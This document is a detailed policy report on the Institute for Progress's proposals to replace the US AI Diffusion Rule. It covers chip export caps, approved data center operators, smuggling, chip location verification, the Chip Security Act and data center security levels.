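# The Institute for Progress on trusted data centers and what should replace the AI Diffusion Rule

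## The Diffusion Rule and the choice between limiting countries and approving operators

The AI Diffusion Rule was a United States export regulation that required a license to ship advanced AI chips to any country and capped the computing power that most countries could receive. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which writes and enforces export controls, issued it in January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration. Four months later, the Trump administration announced that it would withdraw the rule and write a simpler one.

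The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, would replace the AI Diffusion Rule with security conditions on chips, the companies that operate them and the data centers that house them, though no single IFP paper sets out a complete rule. In countries that are not close allies, it prefers American-run cloud services to chip sales.

In its March 2025 response to the government's call for ideas on an AI Action Plan, IFP (2025) describes itself as a non-partisan group working on innovation policy. Tim Fist directs its work on emerging technology. According to his staff page, IFP's *Tim Fist*, he was previously a fellow at the Center for a New American Security, another Washington think tank, and before that was head of strategy at an AI hardware company and a machine-learning engineer. His hardware background is relevant because much of what IFP proposes depends on features that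 chip designers would have to build.

### Why the United States controls AI chips

Companies train and run large AI models on thousands of specialized chips, and American firms, above all Nvidia, design the best ones. BIS restricted exports of these chips to China in October 2022 and extended the controls to more countries a year later. It gave its reasons in the Federal Register's *Expansion of Validated End User Authorization* (2024). Foreign adversaries want the chips to build AI for military use, and advanced models could make it easier to develop cyberweapons or chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. US intelligence agencies had also reported that China was pursuing AI for mass surveillance and intelligent weapons.

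IFP starts from the same premise, calling access to chips the largest advantage the United States has over China in AI. It cites the founder of the Chinese developer DeepSeek, who said his company's problem was the chip embargo, not money. But IFP also warns that broad bans reduce American firms' sales and, over time, give foreign buyers a reason to design American parts out of their products. It adds that such bans do nothing about a chip once a smuggler has it.

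Smuggling is a large part of why export controls aimed at China grew to cover nearly every country. A dealer can buy chips legally in one country and resell them in China, which export officials call diversion. According to the Carnegie Endowment's *The Trump Administration May Be About to Repeal the AI Diffusion Rule* (2025), the Biden administration put controls on Central Asia and the Middle East in 2023, partly out of concern about diversion, and smuggling then appeared in Southeast Asia. Each new set of restricted countries seemed likely to push the trade somewhere else. A worldwide license requirement was one way to avoid adding countries each time the smuggling moved.

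Besides curbing smuggling, the rule's designers wanted to keep the largest computing clusters and the most powerful AI systems in the United States and a small group of allies, while letting ordinary commerce continue elsewhere.

### Three groups of countries

BIS (2025) published the rule on January 15, 2025, under the title "Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion". It took effect on January 13, but companies had until May 15 to comply with most of it.

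The rule sorted the world into three groups. The United States and 18 partners, among them Britain, Germany, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan, faced almost no restrictions. China, Russia and the other countries under a US arms embargo remained cut off. All other countries, including India, Israel, Poland, Switzerland and the Gulf states, were in a middle group. BIS looked at both where a data center was and where the buyer's ultimate parent company had its headquarters, so a Chinese company could not escape the controls by putting its data center in Germany.

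The rule set a cap for each country in the middle group. AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), an unofficial copy of the text, expresses the cap in total processing performance (TPP), which multiplies a chip's speed by the length of the numbers it works on. Each country could receive 790 million TPP in total under ordinary licenses from 2025 through 2027. BIS would presume in favor of approving licenses up to the cap and refuse any beyond it. A government that gave Washington suitable assurances could have its cap raised to as much as double.

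The 790 million TPP is equivalent to about 50,000 Nvidia H100s, the chip usually used for comparison at the time. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits*, a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster, reports a White House estimate that 26.9 million TPP, another figure in the rule, equals roughly 1,700 advanced chips. That is about 15,800 TPP per chip, which also puts 790 million TPP at about 50,000 chips.

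Carnegie thought a middle-group country's basic cap of 50,000 chips over three years would cover much of the commercial demand in most places, since most data centers hold far fewer chips, but expected India to reach it quickly. IFP wrote in March 2025 that the largest data centers then under construction would hold about 100,000 H100s, so the cap equaled half of one such site.

Small orders did not count toward a country's cap. Under an exception for "low processing performance" (LPP), a buyer could receive up to 26.9 million TPP a year, the 1,700 chips mentioned above, without a license. The exception was meant to spare research and small businesses, but IFP soon identified it as a weakness that smugglers could exploit through shell companies.

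### Approved operators

A company that wanted to build a large data center in a middle-group country could also get past the cap by getting itself approved. BIS already had a validated end user (VEU) program, which let pre-vetted buyers in India and China receive certain controlled goods without a separate license for each shipment. On October 2, 2024, three months before the Diffusion Rule, BIS opened a version of the program to data centers in other countries where AI chips needed a license, except countries under an arms embargo.

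The 2024 application was demanding. As the Federal Register notice lays out, an operator had to:

- list its current and potential customers, unless the law forbade it;
- disclose dealings with organizations on US sanctions and export blacklists;
- describe the physical security, monitoring and access rules at each site where it would keep the chips;
- supply plans for cybersecurity, staff screening and incident reporting, and explain how much computing power each use would require;
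- show how it would keep prohibited technology and vendors out of its supply chain.

Officials from the Commerce, State, Defense and Energy departments reviewed the operator's file and considered whether the host country's government had given assurances about safe and secure use. An approved operator had to accept on-site inspections by US officials and report twice a year which chips it held, how it was using them and who its customers were. It could move chips within a country only to another of its own approved locations.

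BIS could add conditions to suit each case. One example it gave was a commitment not to provide computing power above set thresholds to countries of concern. This condition covers remote access, which shipment controls miss because a customer in China can rent chips over a network without importing any.

The 2024 program had no country quotas. The Diffusion Rule kept operator approval but split it into two routes and put numerical limits on both.

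Companies with headquarters in the United States or one of the 18 partners could apply to become universal validated end users. A single approval would let them build anywhere outside the embargoed countries, provided they gave BIS 180 days' notice before chips went to a data center in a new location. In return, an approved company could place no more than 25 percent of its computing power outside the United States and the 18 partners, and no more than 7 percent in any one of those other countries. American companies also had to keep at least half of their computing power in the United States.

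Under the Diffusion Rule, an American cloud company with the equivalent of a million H100s would have had to keep 500,000 in the United States. It could have put up to 250,000 in the middle group of countries, with at most 70,000 in any one country, such as Brazil. Any remainder would have gone to allied countries.

The other route, national validated end user status, was open to companies from anywhere except the embargoed countries, and each approval covered one country. It capped the amount of computing power an operator could have installed in that country, and the cap rose from 633 million TPP in early 2025 (about 40,000 H100s) to just over 5 billion in 2027 (about 320,000). According to Morrison Foerster's summary, BIS set the limits one generation behind what it thought a developer would need to train the most advanced models.

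Operators on either route had to follow security guidelines. They had to meet the standard that the US government applies to cloud services holding its most sensitive unclassified data, and have an outside assessor certify their compliance every year. They also had to screen staff and remove advanced Chinese chips and networking equipment from their supply chains. They needed permission from BIS to train the most advanced models outside the favored countries. Applicants for national status also had to show they could verify that their chips were still in the approved country. The rule suggested measuring how long signals took to travel between the chips and nearby secure servers as one method.

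### What the cap actually limited

Chips sent to approved operators did not count against the country cap. In an example from BIS's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, a company's licensed chips use up part of its host country's allocation until the company receives national status, after which it draws on its own allocation.

The "country cap" limited only what licensed buyers could import without having gone through the approval process, not the total computing power in a country. By 2027, one national operator could have held more than six times as many chips in a country as all of those buyers together, and the rule set no maximum on the number of such operators. The rule combined national quotas with company approvals, although it was commonly described as a quota scheme, and for the biggest projects the approvals already mattered more than the quotas.

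Whether a replacement should rely mainly on limiting countries or on approving operators depends largely on what one thinks the limits were for. If the worry is that chips will leak to China, a vetted operator that accounts for every chip seems a better safeguard than a quota, which does not screen buyers. If the aim is to keep most of the world's AI computing power in the United States and allied countries, vetting does not achieve it. The 50 percent and 25 percent limits make sense only for the second aim, because a data center in Brazil is no more secure when its owner has a bigger one in Ohio.

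Carnegie's recommendations are broadly similar. It would have dropped the 7 percent limit, arguing that it added little to the national security protection already provided by the security requirements and the 25 percent limit. It would still have required American cloud companies to build most of their AI computing power in the United States, and it wanted to keep country groups in some form. It was concerned that without a general framework, the government would face dozens of negotiations and thousands of licensing decisions that it did not have the staff to handle.

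Approvals are also difficult to staff, because they need people who can read security plans and visit sites, whereas a cap needs someone to keep a running total. IFP itself describes BIS as chronically underfunded and understaffed, and reports that one shipment of smuggled AI chips was worth almost twice the bureau's budget for export enforcement.

### The withdrawal and the rule's legal status

The Trump administration announced on May 13, 2025, two days before the main compliance date, that it would rescind the rule. In the press release, *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025), BIS argued that the requirements would have stifled innovation, burdened companies, and harmed relations with dozens of countries by "downgrading them to second-tier status". *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule*, by the law firm Jenner & Block,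 quotes the bureau as calling the rule "overly complex, overly bureaucratic".

These complaints do not all favor the same design. The diplomatic complaint is about ranking countries, and a system of approved operators would probably ease it, at least if companies from every friendly country could apply on similar terms. The complaint about bureaucracy applies more to the approvals, with their inspections and twice-yearly reports, than to the caps, so an administration that took both complaints seriously would have no obvious design to adopt.

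BIS promised a replacement but did not publish one with the announcement. In July 2025, President Trump ordered the Commerce Department to set up an American AI Exports Program within 90 days (Federal Register, 2025). The program supports the export of "full-stack" packages, which bundle American chips with American models and applications. *Promoting the Stack*, an analysis from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), observes that the program can be seen as an alternative to the Diffusion Rule, but one concerned entirely with promoting exports. The order hardly mentions export controls. IFP later sent the government recommendations on how to run the program.

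Meanwhile the Diffusion Rule was still law, because a press release cannot repeal a regulation. BIS had only told its enforcement officers to ignore it. In the resulting confusion, Export Compliance Daily's *State of BIS AI Chip Controls Is Incredibly Unclear Industry Officials Say* (2025) reported in June that some companies had heard they could still use the license exceptions the rule had created, even though BIS planned to rescind it.

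BIS came close to issuing a formal replacement in early 2026. It sent a final rule to the White House for review on February 26 but withdrew it on March 13, according to *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026), a post on Chemical Facility Security News, a personal blog that follows federal rulemaking. The blogger did not know why BIS withdrew the rule.

Two months later, in a decision of May 12, *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), the Government Accountability Office (GAO), the audit agency of Congress, concluded that the Diffusion Rule remained legally in effect until Commerce finished rescinding it. GAO also found that the policy of not enforcing the Diffusion Rule was itself a rule, which Commerce should have submitted to Congress.

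BIS formally removed most of the Diffusion Rule on November 19, 2026, eighteen months after the announcement. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), it did so in a regulation mainly about remote access to chips. BIS kept an exception for chip manufacturing and continued to apply US controls worldwide to advanced chips that foreign factories make with American technology.

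### The IFP texts and their dates

IFP wrote its March 2025 response while the Diffusion Rule was awaiting its compliance date, and in it proposed amending the rule's small-order exception. It did not ask the government to scrap the country caps. By the time it wrote about the exports program, the caps existed only on paper. The main texts, with the dates on which IFP posted them, are:

- October 23, 2024: *How to Build the Future of AI in the United States*, the second part of a series called Compute in America.
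- February 3, 2025: *Compute in America: A Policy Playbook*, on building very large AI clusters quickly in the United States.
- March 17, 2025: *An Action Plan for American Leadership in AI*, the twelve recommendations that IFP had submitted to the government two days earlier.
- March 2, 2026: *America's AI Exports Program*, which IFP had submitted in December 2025.

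## Small orders, smuggling and chips that can prove where they are

In the last part of its March 2025 response, IFP supported keeping export controls, which it called "the main — and perhaps only — obstacle" to China catching up with the United States in AI. Fist (2025) repeated this judgment to a House subcommittee the next month in *Written Testimony of Tim Fist*, but conceded that the controls had "gaps and flaws".

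When officials discover large-scale smuggling or a new military use for a chip, BIS widens the ban. IFP objects that this leads to lost sales. It would still let BIS widen the controls in these cases, but would exempt chips with built-in features that hinder smuggling or misuse. IFP calls these rules conditional export controls and says BIS already has the legal authority to impose them. A chip designer that wanted to keep selling in a newly restricted market would then have a commercial reason to add the features.

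Although IFP wanted some rules loosened, in the same section it asked BIS to restrict Nvidia's H20, a chip designed for the Chinese market that fell outside the controls at the time. The H20 is worse than the H100 for the initial training of a model, but its faster memory makes it about 20 percent quicker at running a finished one. Speed at running models had begun to matter more because newer models do much of their computing while they answer a question, and developers use the output of existing models to train new ones. IFP suggested controlling any data center chip packaged with memory that moves more than two terabytes per second. The H20's memory moved 4 terabytes per second, compared with 1.6 for the best Chinese chip. IFP proposed no exemption from this control for chips with security features.

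### Sixty companies with 1,700 chips each

IFP's first candidate for a conditional control was the LPP exception for small orders. IFP objected that if smugglers set up 60 shell companies and each ordered the yearly limit of 1,700 chips, they would obtain 102,000, enough to fill one of the largest data centers then under construction. It named Malaysia and Singapore among the countries where it thought this could happen.

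The exception looks even larger when compared with the country cap. Thirty buyers each using their full allowance of 26.9 million TPP could together have received 807 million in a single year, more than one country's cap for three years. Ten buyers ordering the maximum every year would have passed the cap by the end of 2027.

IFP does not discuss the exception's conditions, some of which directly affect its calculation. Under BIS's *License Exception Low Processing Performance (LPP)*, the limit applies to the ultimate parent company. Sixty subsidiaries of one owner would share a single allowance, so the calculation holds only if the 60 companies have, or appear to have, different owners. A company with a parent in China gets no allowance. Every buyer must sign a statement that it has not already used up its allowance and will not pass the chips to a prohibited user, and the seller must send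 BIS a copy within 30 days of the shipment. The seller must also notify BIS before sending a shipment of 3.2 million TPP, about 200 H100s. The exception does not cover passing the chips to someone else in the same country, and *New BIS License Type C75*, a government notice to exporters, adds that sales through distributors do not qualify.

These conditions only partly address IFP's concern. They make the scheme clearly illegal and give BIS names and dates it could investigate. But they require notice to BIS rather than its permission, so BIS does not have to establish who owns a buyer before the chips leave, and the purpose of a shell company is to hide its owner. IFP's arithmetic holds if BIS does not check the declarations, though IFP probably overstates how easily 60 new companies could each order the maximum without attracting attention.

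### How many chips reach China

Three months later, Fist returned to the subject of smuggling in *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (Grunewald and Fist, 2025), a working paper for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS) written with Erich Grunewald, a researcher at IAPS. CNAS's announcement of the paper (2025) gives an estimate of 10,000 to several hundred thousand chips smuggled into China in 2024, with a median of about 140,000.

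The two researchers combined public evidence with a probabilistic model, which produced a very wide range of possible totals. At the low end, smugglers took as many chips as six buyers could have ordered under the LPP exception. At the median, they took as many as about 82 buyers could have ordered. Part of the case for a high figure is indirect. CNAS's *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), a summary of the paper, cites China's long history of smuggling American technology, which rarely led to penalties. It also cites the strong incentive to smuggle, since American chips perform better than the ones Chinese buyers can get legally, are in greater supply and have more mature software. Those are good reasons to expect smuggling, but they do little to establish whether the total was 20,000 or 200,000.

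The 2024 figures also aren't evidence that the LPP exception caused any smuggling, because BIS created the exception only in January 2025. Before that, buyers in Malaysia or Singapore generally needed no license, however many chips they bought. The Diffusion Rule therefore tightened controls on those countries, even with the exception, but IFP complains that it left too wide a gap.

### What IFP would change

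IFP's amendment has three steps:

1. BIS would draw up a list of "Restricted LPP Destinations", the countries it suspects of being smuggling hotspots.
2. It would cut the number of chips that a buyer in those countries could receive each year with no conditions. IFP wanted the cut to be substantial but gave no figure.
3. Buyers there could still receive up to the usual 1,700 if the additional chips carried a mechanism, such as location verification, that hinders smuggling or misuse. BIS might also require sellers to find out more about their customers.

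If BIS set the lower limit at 100 chips, the 60 shell companies could obtain 6,000 ordinary chips, and the other 96,000 would have to be chips whose location can be checked. Nothing would change for buyers in countries off the list.

A smuggler could still order verifiable chips and send them to China, but BIS would have a chance of finding out. It could then refuse the same buyer and scrutinize the same supplier the next time, so the amendment does more to prevent repeat smuggling than to stop the first shipment.

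IFP would also keep a list of countries, but it would choose them for their smuggling records, whereas the Diffusion Rule favored a small group of partners and put nearly every other country under a quota. A buyer in a listed country could avoid the lower limit depending on the chip it bought, regardless of its government's relations with Washington.

BIS later adopted something close to the first step. *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors*, its rule of November 2026, requires a license to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, because BIS considers the risk of diversion there higher than normal. However, the exemption depends on who the buyer is. Companies with American headquarters or an American parent do not need the license if they meet reporting requirements. The same rule ended the worldwide license requirement, so buyers in most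 countries no longer need an exception for small orders, and Morrison Foerster reports that BIS removed several of the Diffusion Rule's license exceptions. The regulation IFP wanted to amend is therefore no longer in place. BIS could still apply the idea to the five countries by easing the license requirement for chips that can prove where they are.

IFP hoped to add other mechanisms later, once researchers had developed them. Chips might meter their own use in a way that reveals violations without exposing private data. Designers might sell them in fixed sets, with slow connections to anything outside the set, so that a buyer could not join thousands together to train a large model. Chips might also need a license code, to enforce limits on who uses them and where. IFP says that none of this should introduce "back doors" or "kill switches", but a chip that stops working when its license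 lapses has something very like a kill switch.

### Locating a chip by signal delay

GPS is poorly suited to locating chips, although it can be accurate to about three meters. Its signals don't reach the inside of a data center well, and IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips* cites researchers who built a device to fake them for about $200. Internet addresses are also easy to disguise. IAPS prefers to measure how long a signal takes to arrive, because no signal can travel faster than light.

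A trusted server in a known place, called a landmark, sends the chip a challenge. The chip signs its reply with a secret cryptographic key, which shows that the reply came from that chip and not from a substitute, and the landmark times the round trip. Suppose it takes 10 milliseconds. The signal spent at most 5 milliseconds going each way, and light covers about 300 km in a millisecond, so the chip is no more than 1,500 km from the landmark:

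maximum distance = (10 ÷ 2) × 300 = 1,500 km

Signals in optical fiber travel at about two thirds of that speed, or 200 km per millisecond. If the message went by fiber the whole way, the chip is within 1,000 km of the landmark. Each landmark gives a circle, and the chip must be in the area where the circles overlap.

This is crude compared with GPS, but export enforcement often needs only to establish that a chip is not in China. China's southern coast is roughly 1,900 km from Singapore, so a reply to a landmark in Singapore within 10 milliseconds would rule out China, though it could not show whether the chip was in Singapore or in Kuala Lumpur, about 300 km away. Ruling out China is harder for chips in South Korea, because Seoul is only about 600 km from the Chinese city of Qingdao. A landmark in Seoul would need a reply within 4 milliseconds to exclude Qingdao, assuming the signal travels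 at the speed of light.

The method gives only a maximum distance, and anything that slows the signal makes the chip look farther away than it is. Internet traffic rarely takes the direct route. IAPS describes a message from Moscow to New York that would travel about 11,050 km to cover a distance of 7,500 km. When IAPS applied the strict light-speed limit to real network timings, it concluded that chips in permitted places might fail to prove they were there in more than half of cases. Assuming the signal travels no faster than it does in fiber gives a tighter estimate, but radio and satellite links can be faster, so the chip could be farther away than that estimate allows.

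Even a perfect measurement would show only where the chip is, not what it is computing or whether a customer in China is renting it over a network. If a chip does not reply, a smuggler may have disconnected it, or its owner may have turned it off for repairs.

IAPS thought a software-only system would probably cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years. *Tracking AI Chips*, published in September 2026 by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, was more cautious and called the cost "feasible but non-trivial". CSET favored a central system that times signals, with physical inspections to follow up suspicious results, and thought this would generate leads for investigators and raise smugglers' costs. But it also found significant shortcomings that it thought had received too little attention. CSET wanted companies to be able to try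 different methods before BIS made any one compulsory, and wanted a certified third party to run the servers to avoid conflicts of interest.

### The security objection

The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank in Washington, argues that tracking could make chips less safe. *The Export Control Cascade Part 2*, its November 2026 paper by Mark Dalton, identifies two new targets for hackers. One is the sealed area inside an advanced chip that protects data from the rest of the machine and holds the keys that prove the chip's identity. Dalton argues that if this area has to answer location requests, designers must give it a path to the network, which would defeat its purpose. The other target is the set of landmark servers, between 39 and 500 of them by CSET's figures. They would be connected to every tracked chip, and attackers could flood them with traffic or interfere with the timing.

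The danger to the chip is the more serious of the two. Companies rely on the sealed area to protect valuable models and customer data, and one flaw in a compulsory feature could affect every chip that has it. Still, "would defeat its purpose" seems too strong, because chips already use those keys to prove their identity to distant parties, and a signed reply to a timing request need not reveal anything else. Much depends on the design. IFP itself asked for mechanisms that resist tampering and preserve privacy, but it acknowledged in March 2025 that leading chips were very vulnerable to physical attack, which is a problem for any scheme in which the smuggler has the chip.

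Interference with timing matters less for catching smugglers than Dalton implies. An attacker who delays signals can make a chip look farther from a landmark than it is, but because signals can't travel faster than light, the attacker can't make a chip in China appear to be within a range that excludes China. Delays are more likely to cause many false alarms about honest owners.

### People to follow up the leads

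Someone has to investigate false alarms and chips that do not respond, so IFP's proposals for BIS are at least as important to the scheme as the technology. BIS had asked Congress for an additional $32 million for the 2025 fiscal year, which IFP compared with a quarter of the price of one F-35 fighter. The Air Force planned to buy 1,763 of them. In September 2025, CNAS (2025) also argued that BIS would need more resources, secure facilities and classified workstations to sustain effective enforcement.

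If Congress would not appropriate more, IFP suggested other sources of money and information:

- BIS could charge for some export license applications and similar reviews, such as the shipment-by-shipment checks it makes under an existing exception for certain advanced chips.
- It could keep part of the penalties it collects and use them to reward people who report large smuggling operations, as the Securities and Exchange Commission does for financial fraud.
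- Private citizens could sue companies that break export rules and keep a share of the penalty, as the False Claims Act allows when someone defrauds the government.

Fees would do little about small orders under the LPP exception, because those orders required no application to charge for. The rewards fit the problem much better, because a bookkeeper or freight agent may know who really owns a shell company whose declarations look fine to an official in Washington. IFP did not estimate how much any of the three would bring in.

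### The Chip Security Act

Congress has since considered making chip security compulsory. Members introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a version in March 2026. The bill's main provision, which Rehman (2026) quotes in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, would give the Commerce Department a year from enactment to require a security mechanism on exported covered chips, so that officials could reliably detect diversion. Commerce would choose the mechanism, and the options include signal timing and periodic inspections of the buyer's site. Rehman, a blogger with no legal training, sensibly objects that the inspections need not be a surprise, which would give a dishonest owner time to prepare.

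The bill would require a mechanism that IFP's amendment only encouraged. Under IFP's plan, companies could have kept selling chips without one, though in smaller numbers in the listed countries. A mandate would cover far more chips, but any security flaw in the mechanism would also affect far more of them.

The chip industry has publicly questioned whether the technology is ready, though it may have fewer doubts in private. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, opposed the bill in March 2026 and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who cosponsored the bill, says Nvidia representatives told him the company could do the tracking. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), which summarizes his interview with MIT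 Technology Review, notes that the representatives never put this in writing and that Nvidia did not respond to a request for comment.

The Chip Security Act's best chance of becoming law is as part of the annual defense authorization act, which Congress almost always passes. The House approved its version on July 22 (Ripon Advance, *LaHood's priorities included in House-approved 2027 NDAA*, 2026), and the Senate Armed Services Committee had approved another by mid-October (Cooper and Burke, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization Act*, 2026). In mid-November, the Chip Security Act was one of three chip-security bills that senators were considering adding, and Rehman expected the final text in December.

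## What IFP would require of a secure data center

Location checks can help show that a chip is still in its data center, but they do not stop a hacker from copying the AI model running on it. The most valuable part of a model is its weights, the numbers set during training. Training a leading model takes huge amounts of hardware and electricity, but a thief who copies the weights can run the model at modest cost. IFP therefore proposes security conditions for data centers as well as for chips.

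IFP developed its conditions for American sites in *Compute in America* (2024), a three-part series. Brian Potter wrote the first part, on the engineering of data centers. Fist and Arnab Datta wrote the other two, on where companies would build the largest sites and how the government could keep them in the United States. IFP added its conditions for sites abroad later, in an appendix to its paper on the exports program.

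### Why companies spend too little on security

In the last part of the series, the February 2025 playbook, IFP argues that the market will not produce enough security on its own. AI developers are racing each other, and a company that pays for defenses against China's best state-backed hackers may fall behind rivals that don't. The American public would be better off if every developer paid for these defenses. Companies also lack the expertise to stop such hackers, and IFP thinks they need help from the intelligence agencies.

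Much of the harm from a break-in would also fall on people other than the developer. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, an essay written for IFP, the security researcher Nevo gives the example of a foreign state that hides a backdoor in a model to exploit in wartime, which would not affect the developer's peacetime profits. Nevo also reviewed companies' security commitments and found that Google DeepMind planned a level of security that would not stop cybercrime gangs or its own insiders, even for models that could substantially help someone cause mass casualties.

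Developers have good commercial reasons to protect their secrets, as Nevo accepts. The market-failure argument requires only that they do less than is needed to keep out a determined state, and DeepMind's plan suggests that at least one developer did.

IFP proposed that companies accept security conditions in exchange for something they want, such as electricity. The industry would probably accept this more readily than a rule that binds every developer, which is the obvious remedy for a race between them. But a developer that can find electricity elsewhere can decline, and those that accept could still be at a disadvantage.

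### Faster construction in return for security

The government would designate "Special Compute Zones", parts of the country where companies could quickly build clusters of at least 5 gigawatts. A cluster is a group of computers that can work on the same task. Five gigawatts is the output of several nuclear power plants, and the largest AI clusters of early 2025 were about one fiftieth of that size.

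IFP wanted the government to offer companies in the zones:

- suitable land, including federal property and retired coal plants that already have grid equipment;
- faster permits, partly through exemptions from environmental review;
- priority for scarce equipment such as gas turbines and transformers, using the Defense Production Act, which lets the president move orders needed for national defense to the front of the line;
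- loans for newer kinds of power plant, such as small nuclear reactors and advanced geothermal.

In return, companies would have to protect their supply chains, staff, hardware and networks against the most sophisticated attackers. Federal help has come with security conditions before. Companies that received grants for electricity grids in 2009 had to produce cybersecurity plans, and the Commerce Department can take back subsidies from chipmakers that break their security commitments.

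IFP's figures suggest that speed is worth much more to these companies than cheap power. IFP put the capital cost of a data center at about $45,000 per H100, or $11,250 a year over four years, and the cost of electricity at about $550 per H100 a year. Free electricity would save a company only about 5 percent of what it spends on the hardware. Each month that an installed chip goes without power wastes about $940, or $94 million for a site with 100,000 chips. A company might accept substantial security work to avoid a long delay.

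The 5 GW threshold is a weakness, though. Developers trained every leading model of the time on much smaller clusters, so the conditions would not have protected any of them.

The government has since moved faster on construction than on security. In January 2025, President Biden opened federal land to AI data centers and set initial security requirements, which IFP considered too weak. President Trump revoked Biden's order (Lee 2025, *Securing the Backbone of Artificial Intelligence*) and issued one of his own to speed up permits. The U.S. Army describes its leasing of land to private builders as part of that effort (*Army reaches conditional agreement with private industry for hyperscaled data centers*). DefenseScoop reported in March 2026 that the Army had picked companies for Fort Bliss and Dugway Proving Ground.

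IFP proposed the trade again in November 2025, this time for connections to the electricity grid, and again the next spring. IFP (2026) asked the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission to connect large data centers faster if they could reduce their demand when asked and adopted binding security controls. One utility, Dominion, had requests for about 70 GW waiting, nearly three times the highest demand it had ever served. IFP was mainly worried about sabotage, because a hacker who took over a data center's software could switch gigawatts of demand on and off in a fraction of a second, which the grid is not built to handle. The controls would cover only systems that affect the grid, so they would do little to stop anyone from copying a model.

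### The standards IFP names

For the most advanced American sites, IFP told the government in March 2025 to adapt four existing standards:

- SP 800-171, from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), lists safeguards for sensitive but unclassified government information held by outside organizations.
- CMMC Level 3 is a Defense Department certification for contractors that hold such information and need to protect it from state hackers.
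- FedRAMP High is for cloud services that handle highly sensitive unclassified data. Operators approved under the Diffusion Rule had to meet it too.
- FIPS 140-3, also from NIST, covers the design and operation of hardware that encrypts data and guards the keys.

IFP calls these a useful baseline but says they are neither complete nor well targeted for AI. The closest models for a highly secure site are the government's classified data centers, but those put secrecy first and need far less speed and scale than AI companies' sites, which are designed for performance. Confidential computing can protect data while a chip is processing it, but in March 2025 it covered at most one rack of servers, and a large model trains on thousands of chips at once. Chips can also leak information through their electromagnetic emissions.

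NIST began to fill the gap in July 2026, when it published a draft by Guo and Tomlinson (2026), *AI Data Center Security Analysis*, in response to the Trump administration's call for standards for high-security AI data centers. Guo and Tomlinson observe that hardware in the largest sites fails every day and sometimes every hour, and that these systems are so complex and fast that it is very hard to spot suspicious activity as it happens.

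The draft covers only the computing systems. It leaves buildings, power and cooling controls, supply chains and staff to a related project, although IFP's demands concern several of these. Public comments closed on September 25. The guidance is voluntary, but the law firm Wiley Rein, in *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026), expects it could be included in federal contracts, as earlier NIST publications have been.

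### Security Level 4 and the Defense Department pilot

IFP also set a target based on the attackers a site can withstand. It borrowed the scale from the research institute RAND, where Nevo, Karpur and colleagues defined five security levels in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024). In rough terms, a site at each level can withstand:

- SL-1: amateurs;
- SL-2: professional hackers looking for easy targets;
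- SL-3: cybercrime gangs and insiders;
- SL-4: routine attacks by the most capable state hackers;
- SL-5: the same hackers when the target is a top priority for them.

In March 2025, IFP said that no AI training data center met SL-4, though it thought one could within a few years. It wanted the Defense Department to build and operate a pilot SL-4 cluster. There, the government could develop military uses of AI and try out access controls, monitoring and simulated attacks, and companies could then copy what worked.

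Other estimates from the time support IFP's account. In a May talk, *Security*, Thiergart (2025) estimated that most leading developers were between SL-2 and SL-3, with a few starting on SL-4. Thiergart co-leads a task force of about 40 people from across the industry working out how developers could reach SL-5, so the estimate was informed, though it was still a personal guess.

There is no public sign that the Defense Department has built the pilot. Federal News Network's *DoD strikes deals with major tech firms to deploy AI* (2026) describes the department's agreements to run commercial AI models on classified networks, and the Army is leasing out land, but neither is a government cluster for testing how to protect a model during training. No developer appears to have shown publicly that a training site meets SL-4.

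Researchers have made more progress on designs. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) published a first version of their *SL5 Standard for AI Security* in May, and a NIST (2026) workshop in July included talks on SL-3 and SL-5 standards. In August, RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* concluded that engineers could already build an SL-5 site with proven technology if it only ran finished models. Such a site would have limited outside connections, unchanging software and tight restrictions on entry.

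Those restrictions would be hard to accept during training, when researchers change their code constantly. Nevo also favored starting with small sites for running finished models, partly so that a model that turns out to be dangerous or strategically important could be moved to one in an emergency. That order makes sense for the engineering, but hackers could steal the model before it was moved, so such a site would not replace the secure training cluster IFP asked for.

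### Conditions for data centers abroad

For the exports program, IFP proposed a different set of conditions, modeled on the validated end user program for data centers. They would apply to projects that give a foreign country direct access to "substantial quantities" of advanced computing power, a term IFP does not define. Small exports would stay almost unrestricted. The companies in a large project would have to:

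- submit plans for cybersecurity, physical security and staff security, including how they would report incidents;
- certify that the chips would serve only approved commercial purposes, with no diversion to military, surveillance or other uses that harm US security;
- keep the hardware at the approved location;
- promptly tell BIS about any sale of the chips, and about any violation or risk of diversion they discover;
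- keep records of what they received, when they received it and where it is;
- let BIS inspect the site and see the records at any time.

IFP would consider stricter terms for countries known for chip smuggling or for using technology to abuse human rights. Under those terms, data centers there would have to meet FedRAMP High, the larger NIST catalog of controls it draws from (SP 800-53), National Security Agency guidance and Defense Department building standards. Chip vendors would have to add location verification, and the US government might require the host country to act against smugglers.

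IFP suggests these as measures the Commerce Department could require. IFP would reward companies that comply, for instance by having BIS process their license applications faster. It also argues that complying would leave companies better prepared if the US later tightened export controls on a country where they had already built data centers.

| Area | Advanced American sites | Large projects abroad | Added in high-risk countries | Main threat |
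|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | CMMC Level 3, FedRAMP High and SP 800-171, adapted for AI | The companies' own plan | SP 800-53, FedRAMP High, National Security Agency guidance | Stolen weights, sabotage |
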